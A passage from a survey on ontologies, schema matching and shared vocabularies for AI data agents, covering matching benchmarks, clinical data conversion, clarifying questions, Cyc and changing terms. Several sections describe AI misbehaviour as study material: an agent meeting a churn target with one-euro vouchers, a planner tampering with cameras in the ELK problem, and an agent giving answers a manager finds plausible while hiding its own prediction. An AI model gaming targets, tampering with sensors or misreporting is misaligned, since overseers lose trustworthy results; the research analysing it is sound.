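| Conference ontologies in translation | 0.87, 0.10 | Not entered | LSMatch-Multilingual: 0.79, 0.30 |
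| Knowledge graphs from fan wikis | 0.90, 0.68 | Not entered | DogMa: 0.91, 0.89 |
| Relations beyond equivalence | 0.31, 0.17 | Not entered | LogMap-Bio: 0.45, 0.15 |

The anatomy scores are good in large part because many classes are easy to match. Pairing classes with the same name, after minor clean-up, gives a precision of 0.997 and a recall of 0.62. Of the remaining pairs, whose names differ, Matcha found 82%, Agent-OM 70% and LogMap 60%.

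In the digital humanities, LogMap found most of the correct pairs but also many wrong ones, while Agent-OM proposed few wrong pairs but missed about two thirds of the correct ones. Either kind of error can lead an agent to give a wrong answer with no sign of a problem, because a wrong pair brings in unrelated data and a missing pair leaves data out, as the missing mapping for wellbore W2 did in the Statoil example.

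A matcher's confidence isn't always reliable either. In the circular economy track, every pair that Matcha matched with its highest confidence was wrong. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues reported the score at whichever confidence threshold worked best, a choice that requires the reference list.

Language models have done better at reviewing doubtful correspondences than at matching whole ontologies. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2026) describes a method in which a model checks only the correspondences that a classical matcher is uncertain about. LogMapLLM applied it in the 2025 campaign with Gemini 2.5, now an old model. On the anatomy test, precision rose from 0.92 to 0.96 and recall fell from 0.85 to 0.84. Judging by the published totals, the output contained about 68 fewer wrong correspondences and 10 fewer correct ones. The running time rose from 8 seconds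 to about 500.

The biomedical track, Bio-ML, has five pairs of large ontologies on diseases, drugs and the body. Without training examples, LogMapLLM had a higher F-measure than plain LogMap on all five pairs, by 1.5 to 4.6 percentage points. Agent-OM scored below plain LogMap on all four pairs it attempted. On one pair, about tumours, it scored 0.21 against LogMap's 0.74.

A much smaller test was less encouraging about language models as reviewers. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) asked two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model to match terms between very abstract ontologies used in defence. One version chose the answer that a reasoner had certified in six of 12 cases, and the other did so in seven. The paper concludes that language models are good at suggesting candidates and poor at deciding between them, but 12 questions and one fairly small model are weak evidence for a general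 claim.

### When terms only overlap

Most matchers look for equivalent terms, but independently designed classifications may have few of them. The track on relations beyond equivalence includes two standard lists of product categories, GPC and UNSPSC. Only 255 of the correspondences in their reference list, about 1.3%, are equivalences. In another 1,627, one category contains the other, and in the remaining 17,738, the two partly overlap.

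If one company's "kitchen equipment" partly overlaps with another's "household appliances", an agent can't add up sales across the two without knowing which products belong to both. On the five pairs of product classifications, no system's average F-measure exceeded 10%. A more lenient score that gave credit for partly correct relations stayed below 13%.

Another track shows how much some matchers depend on names. The task is to match unnamed records that link a drug, a gene variant and an effect on the patient. LogMap matched none of them. When the organisers added names, LogMap matched the records, but changing the linked drugs and genes did not change its answers. Matcha matched unnamed records in tiny trials but ran out of memory on the full task.

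Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report that the best systems have made little substantial progress on the long-running tests of matching ontology classes. Public tests may also overstate a method's accuracy. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* describes a 2024 study in which a prompt that had worked on OAEI's tests lost most of its accuracy on a larger, unpublished task. The researchers attributed the drop to the larger number of candidates and the presence of broader and narrower terms. Language models may also have seen the public answers during training, though the study doesn't establish this.

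### Matching hospital columns to a common model

Schema-matching researchers often use clinical data. One common test is to match the columns of MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, to OMOP, the common model that N3C also uses. The task is realistic, since Paris, Lamer and Parrot (2021) fully converted MIMIC to OMOP in *Transformation and Evaluation of the MIMIC Database*.

Matchmaker, a system built on language models, picked the right OMOP column for about 62% of the MIMIC columns tested. In *ConStruM*, Chen, Zhang and Jagadish (2026) rebuilt it with GPT-4.1 and got 95 of 155 right (61%). On synthetic patient records from Synthea, their version got 26 of 38 right (68%). At 61% per column, the chance of getting three columns right is about 23% if errors are independent.

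The test is easier than real work in one respect, because every column has a counterpart and the matcher never has to return "no match". It also doesn't require conversions, so a matcher that paired two glucose columns in different units without converting the values would get a perfect score.

Columns can be hard to match when their meaning is clear only from the columns around them. MIMIC has a column CHARTTIME for when someone made an observation and another, STORETIME, for when staff entered or validated it. Given only the description of CHARTTIME, a matcher might pair it with either "observation time" or "recorded time", but the description of STORETIME resolves the ambiguity. ConStruM therefore adds to the prompt summaries of the part of the schema around each column and notes on how similar columns differ.

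Chen and colleagues tested this on two long-running US household surveys, where the task was to find the same question in a later year. They chose questions that had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the survey. GPT-5.4 got 52% of 415 cases right from the candidates' descriptions alone, 84% with both full schemas, and 95% with the context ConStruM selected. In a stricter comparison that used the same candidates and instructions, it got 96% right with the selected context and 83% with the full schemas. This fits the evidence from the Data Agent Benchmark that accurate but irrelevant hints can mislead an agent.

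The same researchers designed ConStruM and the survey tests, and its gains varied by model and dataset. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, accuracy on one survey rose only from 41% to 49%. ConStruM matched one more column correctly than the rebuilt Matchmaker on MIMIC and made no difference on Synthea.

Plain descriptions seem to help more on the clinical data. *Towards Scalable Schema Mapping using Large Language Models* (2025) used the same two clinical datasets and found that describing columns in ordinary language improved matching more than any other information tested. Many of the columns have no description, so writing some may be a better use of effort than building a more elaborate matcher.

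A correct match can also be a lucky guess. *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (2026), an audit of a system that uses language models to combine medical datasets, distinguishes between a label that agrees with the reference and one that the available evidence supports. For example, a model might label an undocumented column "glucose, mg/dL" because that unit is common in the United States. If the guess is right, it counts as correct in an accuracy score, but the same reasoning would fail at a hospital that uses a different unit.

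### What conversion to a common model loses

Even a perfect matcher can't preserve everything when two data models categorize information differently. *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (Kohler, Boscá and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in converting data to OMOP from openEHR, a standard for detailed clinical records. openEHR defines each clinical concept, such as a diagnosis or a blood pressure reading, in a reusable template called an *archetype*. The researchers wrote conversion rules for 198 archetypes, nearly all that had been published, and counted the cases where OMOP had no suitable place for the information.

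| Problem | How often |
|---|---|
| No standard OMOP code for what a record is about | 25 of 291 (8.6%) |
| No standard OMOP code for one of the permitted values | 20 of 283 (7.1%) |
| An item has no field of its own in the target table | 1,996 of 2,289 (87.2%) |
| One OMOP column receives several different items | 35 of 87 (40.2%) |

Only four of the 16 items in an openEHR diagnosis fit directly into OMOP's table of conditions: the name, start, end and status. Another 11, including severity, body site and certainty, have to go into separate records with links back to the diagnosis. OMOP has no place for the remaining item, the time when a clinician recognised the problem.

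The 87.2% therefore measures scattering more than loss. Most of the scattered items in a diagnosis survive, but an agent has to know to follow the links to find them. For ten of the 11 links, OMOP has no standard code for the relationship, so the agent would have to infer it from the linked record. An agent that looked for severity in the table of conditions would not find it, and might wrongly report that nobody had recorded it.

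Overloaded columns are a more direct cause of misreading. In 21 of the 35 cases, the column holds dates or times, and the conversion to OMOP may fill it from any of several clinically distinct events. Two hospitals could choose different events and both produce valid OMOP data. An agent that calculated waiting times across the two hospitals would then be comparing different intervals.

Some distinctions are lost in conversion. The openEHR scale for heart failure separates class IIIa from class IIIb, but the OMOP vocabulary has only class III, so Kohler and colleagues converted both to class III, and the original class can't be recovered from the converted record. The 8.6% and 7.1% don't include cases like this, in which a broader term was available.

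These figures count each kind of item once, however often it occurs, and common items tend to have codes. Studies of actual records report better results. *Transforming Estonian health data to the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership* reports that an average of 95% of more than 100 million entries, from a tenth of Estonia's population, received a standard OMOP code, though that code may be less specific than the original. *Transforming and evaluating electronic health record disease phenotyping algorithms*, a case study on heart failure, reports "very low information loss", but a study of one disease needs only some of the fields.

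Better software may not prevent the losses that occur in conversion. *Toward bidirectional FHIR–OMOP CDM transformations using TermX* also found some loss between OMOP and FHIR, the standard for exchanging health records, and attributed it mainly to their different purposes and structures. OMOP has a few simple tables so that researchers can run one analysis at many hospitals, while openEHR has detailed templates so that clinicians can document care. An agent that needs the lost detail would do better to query the original records.

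### How far people agree

All of these scores depend on people's judgements about which terms match, and people don't always agree. One version of the reference list for OAEI's conference track scores each correspondence by the share of a group of people who accepted it. When the organisers counted only correspondences with at least 50% support, recall rose from 0.50 to 0.62 for the matcher LogMapLt and from 0.42 to 0.53 for LSMatch, while precision stayed the same for both. The matchers' output hadn't changed, so the reference list must have shrunk, and the figures imply that about a fifth of the original correspondences lacked that much support.

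Agreement can be much higher on factual questions. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), pairs of experienced staff answered questions for clinical registries from patients' records and agreed about 98% of the time. By contrast, engineers agreed only 58% of the time on the columns that Zanoli and colleagues identified as unreliable.

A raw percentage can exaggerate agreement if one answer is very common. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

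κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

Suppose two people each answer "no" to 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions. They would agree by chance on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. If they agree on 98%, kappa is (0.98 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.79. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The registry study mixes many kinds of questions, so its kappa could be higher or lower.

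People can also correct a matcher's proposals, but their mistakes reduce the benefit. OAEI simulates this by having a program answer a matcher's questions with a chosen error rate. On the conference ontologies, the F-measures were:

| Matcher | No help | No errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| LogMap | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

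When the simulated user gave wrong answers 20% of the time, both matchers did slightly worse than with no help, because most of the candidate pairs are wrong. At a 10% error rate, ALIN asked about 547 pairs, of which around 68 seem to have been correct. The simulated user would accept about 61 of those and about 48 of the 479 wrong ones, so nearly half of the accepted pairs would be wrong. The false alarms in query checking arise in the same way.

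The program's errors are random, but real people probably tend to get the same confusing pairs wrong, so a second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake.

### Agents that settle meanings as they work

Matching two whole ontologies in advance is wasteful if an agent needs only a few of their terms. *EcoTable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the users' questions instead. Its system finds the tables needed to answer them, uses a small model to estimate which columns could join those tables, and has a language model verify only the most promising joins. It then writes code to make the data compatible, for instance by splitting "Regular (Version 1)" into a service type and a version.

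The verification step catches columns that look alike but hold different data. In the paper's example from online retail, change_type holds the category of a revision, while type_hint holds a tag for the current stage of an order. On more than 200 questions over four datasets, Wang and colleagues report more than 30% higher accuracy than earlier methods, at about a fifth of the cost in language-model calls. Some of the researchers work at Kuaishou, a Chinese technology company.

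When the data belong to someone else, an agent may have to ask the owner's agent what a term means. Researchers call this *ontology negotiation*. In 2002, Sidney Bailin and Walt Truszkowski described a protocol in which agents that find a conflict between their ontologies interpret, clarify and explain terms step by step until they have enough in common for the task. They demonstrated it on two scientific archives, one from NASA and one from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency.

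Negotiation begins only when an agent notices a problem. If hospital A's agent asks for BloodSugarTest and hospital B's agent doesn't know the term, it can ask for an explanation. But if both use the word "glucose" and record it in different units, neither has a reason to ask. It would be safer for the agents to compare results for a sample that both laboratories had measured, because values of 5.5 and 99 would reveal the difference in units.

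An older message format from FIPA, a standards body for software agents, had a field where the sender could name the ontology that gave the message its meaning. Two widely used protocols for today's agents rely on ordinary language to convey most of the meaning.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects language models to tools and data. Each tool has a name, an input schema, and usually a description, and its developer can add an output schema. An output schema can require glucose to be a number, but the unit appears only if the developer includes it, for instance in a field's name or description. A tool could therefore return 5.5 without a unit and still comply with the protocol.

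Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents give each other tasks. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills in words, tags and examples and lists the formats it accepts, such as plain text or JSON. JSON specifies how to write a value but not what the value measures. A2A lets developers add their own metadata, so two hospitals could agree to send a LOINC code and a unit with every result, but they would have to enforce that agreement themselves.

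## What a shared vocabulary does for an agent's goals

An agent that reads every value, code and unit correctly can still work towards the wrong result. It may misread a word in the request. The request may leave a detail unspecified, so the agent has to guess or ask. Or the agent may understand the request and meet the stated target, but the target poorly represents what the person wanted. Shared definitions can prevent many misread words and supply some unspecified details, but they do little to correct a poor target.

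### Cutting churn with one-euro vouchers

Suppose a shop asks an agent to cut churn, the rate at which customers leave. The shop's ontology defines churn as the share of customers who have bought nothing for 90 days, which helps keep the agent from misreading it as closed accounts.

The request also leaves details unspecified, such as how much the agent may spend. An ontology can settle general questions, for instance whether someone who registered but never bought anything counts as a customer. But it probably won't contain this campaign's budget, so the agent has to ask.

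The agent asks, gets a budget and finds 200 customers who are about to lapse, which would put churn at 20%. It sends each of them a one-euro voucher. Half of them spend it on something that costs a euro and never come back. Those 100 have now made a purchase within 90 days, so only the other 100 count as churned, and measured churn is 10%. The shop has given away 100 euros' worth of goods and gained nothing, even though everyone shared the definition of churn and the agent read it correctly.

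Before the campaign, 90 days without a purchase was probably a reliable sign that a customer had left. The vouchers made it unreliable. Once people aim at a measure, it tends to stop indicating what it used to, which economists call Goodhart's law.

The shop could stop counting purchases that a voucher covers in full, but an agent could then offer one euro off an item that costs €1.01. Profit per customer over the next year would be a better target, though the shop would have to wait a year for the figure. An ontology does make the trick easier to discover. If it has separate terms for purchases and vouchers, a manager can check how many of the "retained" customers paid with a voucher and find that 100 did.

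The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. An ontology can record where a goal came from, who authorised it and what counts as completing it, but it can't determine which values a system should adopt. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) expects agents to consider the decision the user is trying to make, as well as the local definitions of measures. A capable language model may well infer that the shop wants customers who return. It could then ask whether token purchases should count, but the definition of churn doesn't require it to.

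### How a definition settles an open request

Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, give a precise test for whether a request is open. For a question q, a database D and background knowledge K, let

f(q, D, K) = the set of non-equivalent queries that correctly answer q

Two queries are non-equivalent if they would return different results for some possible contents of the database. A question is unanswerable if the set of queries is empty, and ambiguous if the set contains two or more.

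An ontology is part of K, the agent's knowledge. "Which customers have churned?" is ambiguous without a definition, because 60 days and 90 days give different queries. The shop's definition leaves only one. But more knowledge can also make a question ambiguous. If the marketing glossary uses 60 days and the finance glossary uses 90, there are two possible queries again. Some questions also depend on facts that no general ontology would contain, such as who is asking for "my customers".

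*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) uses a semantic layer to detect ambiguity by lookup. In its system, QueryProof, "gross revenue" matches one defined measure, so the agent can proceed. "Revenue" matches two, so a fixed rule makes the system ask which one is meant. When Lee instead let a small language model choose between the candidates, it guessed wrongly far more often than it saved a needless question.

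On 80 test tasks, QueryProof answered correctly 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a larger model without the semantic layer. This is weak evidence for the lookup, because none of the ambiguous test questions matched two defined measures. Lee also found and removed five phrases that had leaked into the system from the test questions. The lookup can detect an ambiguity only if someone has defined both meanings. If a shop had only one definition of churn, the lookup would return a single match even if the user meant something else, such as closed accounts.

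### Whether agents ask

Most agents have no such rule and must detect missing information on their own. Researchers test this with simulated users, usually language models that are given the missing information and reveal it only in reply to a relevant question.

Many of these tests start from clear questions and remove information. In *BIRD-INTERACT*, Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the wording vague and deleted definitions from a knowledge base. In one case they deleted the entry for AVS, a term that "urgent care" depended on and that itself depended on two other terms. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps or contradictions into each task, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no time limit for "quick".

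Sullutrone and colleagues had language models write ambiguous questions, then paired each question with two simulated users who meant different things by it. An agent that answers without asking can satisfy only one of them, unless it returns both results. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for ambiguities that arise naturally in unmodified databases. For example, "issues opened in 2025" on GitHub might or might not include old issues reopened that year.

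Huo and colleagues' test was very hard for the models of its time. GPT-5 completed 17% of 600 tasks, each of which also included a follow-up request. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, later took 171 tasks from the smaller version of this benchmark, keeping only those that Claude Opus 4.8 could solve once it had every clarification. The table shows the share of correct answers on ambiguous questions in the newer tests:

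| Test | Agent | Could not ask | Could ask | Told in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8% | 74.3% | 100%, by selection |
| Sullutrone and colleagues | Average of ten models | 20.3% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Not reported | 57.9% | 67.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-6 Sol | Not reported | 51.8% | 74.6% |
| Trinh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Near zero | 39.3% | 90.7% |
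| Trinh and colleagues | GPT-5.3-Codex | Near zero | 5.3% | 86.0% |

The rows aren't comparable because the researchers selected tasks differently. Trinh and colleagues' test is especially strict because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass, though it gets three attempts. Sullutrone and colleagues also told the ten models they tested what kind of ambiguity each question contained. When the models had to identify the kind of ambiguity themselves, their average fell from 64.6% to 53.7%.

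In every row, agents did worse when they had to find out what the user meant than when they knew in advance, and this was a bigger problem than writing the SQL. In Sullutrone and colleagues' test, once an agent had asked a relevant question and got a reply, its accuracy was within three percentage points of an agent that knew the meaning from the start. But the models classified about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable, and asked about those in only 15% of conversations. They did better with unanswerable questions, giving an acceptable explanation of the problem 82% of the time.

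A newer model isn't necessarily better at detecting ambiguities. In Hu and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Sol wrote better SQL than GPT-5 but found all the ambiguities in only 41% of tasks, compared with 59% for GPT-5. But in every task where GPT-5 found all the real ambiguities, it also flagged some that didn't exist.

Comparing several models' answers can't reliably replace asking the user what a question means. When at least five of Sullutrone and colleagues' models leaned towards one meaning of a question, 94% of them leaned towards the same one, although the simulated users were split evenly. A correct answer doesn't prove that a model understood the question either. In 40% of Li and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 got the right result but left at least one ambiguity unresolved.

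### Getting agents to ask more

When Li and colleagues gave the agent all the information about the database at the start, instead of letting it look things up, it asked fewer questions and its accuracy fell by four to five points on each of three datasets. Each drop is only 8 to 14 tasks, so the effect may be small, but it is plausible that an agent that has read a lot becomes confident too early. A team that gives its agent a long ontology should check that the agent still asks about what the ontology leaves out.

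Agents need to look at the data before they can ask good questions. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in Trinh and colleagues' SQL tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the request.

Forcing an agent to ask more questions also improves its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 65% of Li and colleagues' tasks correctly when told to ask two questions and 89% when told to ask ten. But when it was told to ask ten, nearly half of its questions concerned unimportant details or things the user couldn't answer.

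Li and colleagues' own method, PlanPool, is more selective. The agent explores the database and lists questions, and the software won't accept a query until the agent has asked or deliberately dropped each one. This addresses a problem they had observed: agents planned sensible questions but forgot them after a few replies. On the 171 tasks, the agent raised 88% of the ambiguities, up from 74%, and accuracy rose from 74% to 81%. On a second set of 225 tasks, the agent again raised more ambiguities, but accuracy didn't change.

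Asking can also be less work for the user. Hu and colleagues had agents present each ambiguity as a multiple-choice question or a number to adjust. With o4-mini, an older model, this was about as accurate as free conversation and took roughly half the estimated effort. An ontology could supply some of the choices, such as the two definitions of revenue.

### Asking too late

A late question does little harm if the agent is only reading data, but an agent that acts may already have done damage by the time it asks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight before finding out that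 they couldn't make the new booking, and only then reported a problem.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They withheld part of the instructions and supplied it at a fixed point in the agent's work. When the missing part was the goal, agents that received it 10% of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks, and those that received it at 30% succeeded on 50%. Agents that received it at 70% did no better than agents that never received it, which succeeded on 40%. These figures come from small groups of tasks. In a separate trial, agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in about half of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

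The kind of missing information also matters. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed goals, rules, data sources or background knowledge from tasks that agents could otherwise complete. On one set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 92% of the time without background knowledge, such as jargon and business logic, but only 37% of the time without a rule or threshold. Judging by the percentages, only about a dozen tasks tested missing background knowledge, but the result still suggests that an ontology should include cut-offs, like the 90 days in the definition of churn, as well as explanations of terms.

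GROUND's results on undefined measures fit the same pattern, since the models sometimes invented a formula instead of refusing. But all these SQL tests treat the user's intended query as the right answer, so they don't test whether an agent would question a clear request to cut churn.

### When an agent's model of the world changes

The churn target failed because purchases stopped reflecting loyalty. Alignment theorists have studied a deeper version of the problem, in which the things a goal refers to may not exist in the agent's model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asks what happens to a goal when an agent replaces that model. De Blanc calls the model an "ontology", meaning the agent's own working model rather than a published document.

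Suppose an agent knows only classical physics, and its programmers gave it the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, leaving the goal without an obvious meaning.

The proposed solution is to translate the new model's states into the old one's. If U gives the value of each old state, and φ(t | s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state t, then

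value of s = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t), summed over all old states t

De Blanc looks for the translation φ that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. If an agent translates a state into the other model, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what its own model predicts.

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns there are five squares. A computer search found a translation that matches each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one and splits the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The right-hand end therefore keeps its value of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

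A goal partway along the corridor is harder to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. But the programmer may have cared about being one step from the left-hand wall, in which case the middle square should be worth nothing. The structure of the two models doesn't show what the programmer cared about.

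The method is also ad hoc, by the paper's own account, and too slow for large models. One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because the possible inputs don't change when the model does. According to the paper, however, a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes that people want in the world, and an agent might manipulate it, much as the voucher campaign manipulated the purchase records.

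### Translating between an AI's concepts and human ones

Today's language-model agents usually receive goals in words, not as values for listed states, which raises the question of whether an agent's internal concepts match those words. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that chooses actions whose predicted sensor readings look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever is happening. The model's internal state may reflect the tampering even though its predicted images don't show it.

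People could train the system to answer questions such as "Has anyone tampered with the camera?", using cases where they know the answer. The system could do equally well in training by translating the model's internal state into human terms or by predicting what a person who saw the images would believe. These two strategies give different answers only when the images fool people, and people can't label those cases correctly.

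In its report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC tests proposals through a game in which a "builder" suggests a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. Richer training data didn't solve the problem in this game, because the breaker could always suppose that the AI's concepts were organised differently from human ones.

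A published ontology doesn't remove this difficulty. Gruber's notion of commitment concerns a program's observable behaviour, so an agent can comply fully whatever its internal concepts are. Software can reject a message with an undefined term or a query that breaks an axiom, but it can't check the agent's internal state. The shop's agent could correctly report 100 customers as retained while internally predicting that none of them will buy again. If the ontology has no term for that prediction, the agent doesn't have to report it. Adding a term such as "likely to return" would let a manager ask for the prediction, but the agent might still give whatever answer the manager would find plausible.

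For most database work, this may not matter. An agent that always picks the column people would pick is useful however it represents the column internally, and people can check its answers against the data. The argument is strongest when nobody can check the answer independently.

Another reply is that different learners may arrive at similar concepts because the world's structure favours some ways of dividing it up. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. Some evidence for it comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh and colleagues found that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. If an AI already has a concept close to "customer who will come back", training might need only a few examples to attach the right word to it.

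But broad similarity doesn't guarantee a match on the concept a goal depends on. If the hypothesis is true, the wrong strategy in the camera example is also easier to learn, because "what a person would believe" is a natural concept that a system trained on human writing is likely to have. The examples would still have to distinguish what a person would believe from what is true, and an ontology can't supply such examples if nobody knows the right answers.

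## Missing terms and changing meanings

The hospital ontology has no term for whether a patient had eaten before a blood test. If a doctor asks an agent for the average fasting glucose, the agent has four options, and only one reliably shows the doctor that something is missing.

The agent can use the nearest term, GlucoseResult, and average all the results. That query is valid, but the average will probably be too high because glucose rises after a meal. The agent can also invent a property such as fastingGlucose. It can search the raw tables instead of the ontology, where it might find a column called FST and guess that it means "fasting". Or it can stop and report that the ontology has no term for fasting glucose.

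An invented term does little harm if the database rejects it. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), 97.6% of the queries that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing the schema referred to things that didn't exist, and the Oracle database returned an error each time. In SPARQL, an invented term doesn't cause an error. If no triple uses fastingGlucose, a query for it finds nothing and a count returns 0, so an agent could report that no patient had taken a fasting test.

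Searching the raw data is more flexible, and dbt Labs recommends it as a fallback for questions its semantic layer can't express. But the agent then has to work without the definitions when the meaning of the data is least clear.

Stopping is safest, and a good explanation includes what the user can do next. Sullutrone and colleagues separate requests that need data the database doesn't hold from requests that need a missing rule. An agent can't list a university's administrative staff from a database without staff records, whatever anyone adds to the ontology. But if the database holds numeric grades and a user asks for letter grades, adding a conversion rule is enough. In the fasting example, a new term helps only if at least one hospital recorded whether its patients had eaten.

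### How much established ontologies cover

SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary for health records, has over 300,000 formally defined concepts, so it is a good test of how complete a large ontology can be. *Developing a Thai User Interface Terminology* found that SNOMED CT fully matched 85.5% of common clinical terms in Thai primary care and at least partially matched 98%. The earlier evaluations it cites from several countries found coverage of 83% to 87%. Coverage can be higher for a narrow subject, such as the illnesses that define AIDS, for which a Kenyan study found 99%.

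Coverage is lower away from the core of medicine. Schuler, Sedlmayr and Henke (2026), in *Assessing the Terminological Representation of Context Factors in Clinical Decision-Making*, looked up 189 factors that influence doctors' decisions, such as patients' preferences and conditions at the hospital. They found some match for 81.5%, but only 57% had a SNOMED CT concept with the same meaning. The other matches were broader, narrower or overlapping. An agent that accepted one of those would be using the nearest term instead of an exact one, as in the fasting example.

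SNOMED CT had a match for 70 of the 75 factors about patients, but for only seven of the 14 about institutions. Fourteen is a small number, but it makes sense that a clinical vocabulary would be weakest on how hospitals are organised. A manager's questions may therefore involve more missing terms than a doctor's.

Some missing terms can be built from existing ones. *A health terminological system for inherited retinal diseases* found no SNOMED CT concept for 26 of its 158 diseases, but the researchers could express 11 of the 26 by combining concepts. Schuler and colleagues ruled out such combinations because they wanted to find the gaps. They found most of their 35 unmatched factors in other vocabularies, though often only as partial matches. Using several vocabularies fills gaps but brings back the problem of matching terms between them.

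An ontology can also include a term without defining it. According to *Structural Patterns under X-Rays*, a 2007 study found that 51% of SNOMED CT's concepts had no stated difference from the broader concept above them. The figure is old, but it shows that a coverage percentage can include many terms that the ontology doesn't define. A program can infer only that such a concept is some kind of the broader one, so an agent has to rely on the name.

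These studies start from lists of terms that people need. Real data can also use terms that aren't declared in the ontology. For example, four heavily used properties are missing from Rhea's ontology, so the gaps aren't limited to rare cases.

### Cyc and the cost of covering everything

The best-known attempt to write down nearly everything is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Its builders wanted to give a program the common sense that writers assume their readers have, such as knowing that people must be awake to eat. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) suggested that the system could serve as a standard ontology for the web and electronic commerce, and link databases whose owners had never agreed on a schema.

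By then the project had taken about a hundred person-years and contained roughly 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten axioms. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reports that by 2023 it had taken 2,000 person-years and contained tens of millions of axioms. *Cyc*, Liu's critical obituary of the project, puts the cost at $200 million for 30 million rules. That is about $7 per rule, although the money presumably also paid for the software that reasons with them.

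Much of the work went into finding the right level of generality. An axiom that two physical objects don't share physical parts was better than one saying only that two horses don't share a leg. Generalising further would have been a mistake, because two objects can share an owner or a country of origin. Good generalisations also saved a lot of writing. One rule about biological classification replaced around a hundred million separate statements such as "no moose is a mouse".

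Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less of this done in total, partly because their work became less coherent. They also concede that Cyc's knowledge is still often not broad or deep enough. Liu is harsher, concluding that Cyc never reached "intellectual maturity" and shows no evidence of general intelligence. A company's ontology doesn't need general intelligence, so that failure matters less here than the gaps in coverage, which Cyc's founder acknowledged after four decades on the project.

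Cyc's answer to conflicting statements has held up better. At first, the builders put all the statements into one pool and tried to word each so that it held everywhere. This was awkward, because even "you can usually see people's noses" is false in total darkness. They then assigned every statement to one or more *contexts*, each with its own list of assumptions. A statement can move to another context if it takes along any assumptions that the two contexts don't share. For example, the statement about noses becomes "if there is enough light, you can usually see people's noses" when it moves to a context that says nothing about light.

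When someone enters a statement into Cyc that contradicts an existing one, a tool points out the conflict. The person then works out the context in which each statement is true, such as a range of years, and assigns the statement to it. Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts by 2023. A query for Jedi returns several in the Star Wars context and none in the real-world context.

Contexts suit businesses well because marketing can keep its 60-day definition of churn in one context and finance its 90-day definition in another. A figure that moves from marketing's context into a company-wide report has to be labeled "after 60 days". But the agent still has to work out which context a question belongs to, and it can't tell from "What was churn last month?" alone.

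### Four ways a term can change

A complete ontology would still go out of date. Whether anyone notices depends on the kind of change:

| Change | Example | What an old query does |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | "Churned" becomes "lapsed" | Fails in SQL, finds nothing in SPARQL |
| Split | "Customer" now covers only people, and companies get a new term | Runs, but leaves out the companies |
| Merged | "Customer" now also covers companies | Runs, but includes too much |
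| Redefined under the same name | "Churned" changes from 90 days to 60 | Runs, and counts different customers |

A renamed term is the easiest to handle, because the old name can stay as a synonym. A split or merger changes the list of terms, so someone can find it by comparing the two versions of the ontology. A redefinition is the most dangerous, because the name, the data type and often the column stay the same, and every check on classes, domains and ranges still passes.

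*5W1H+Which* (2026) distinguishes a change in the world, a corrected interpretation of a record, and a change to the ontology. If a company moves a service from its own server to the cloud, the facts about that service change, but the ontology still needs its class for local servers. The distinction matters when a metric changes. If churn rises by eight points, customers may have left, someone may have corrected misfiled records, or the definition of churn may have changed.

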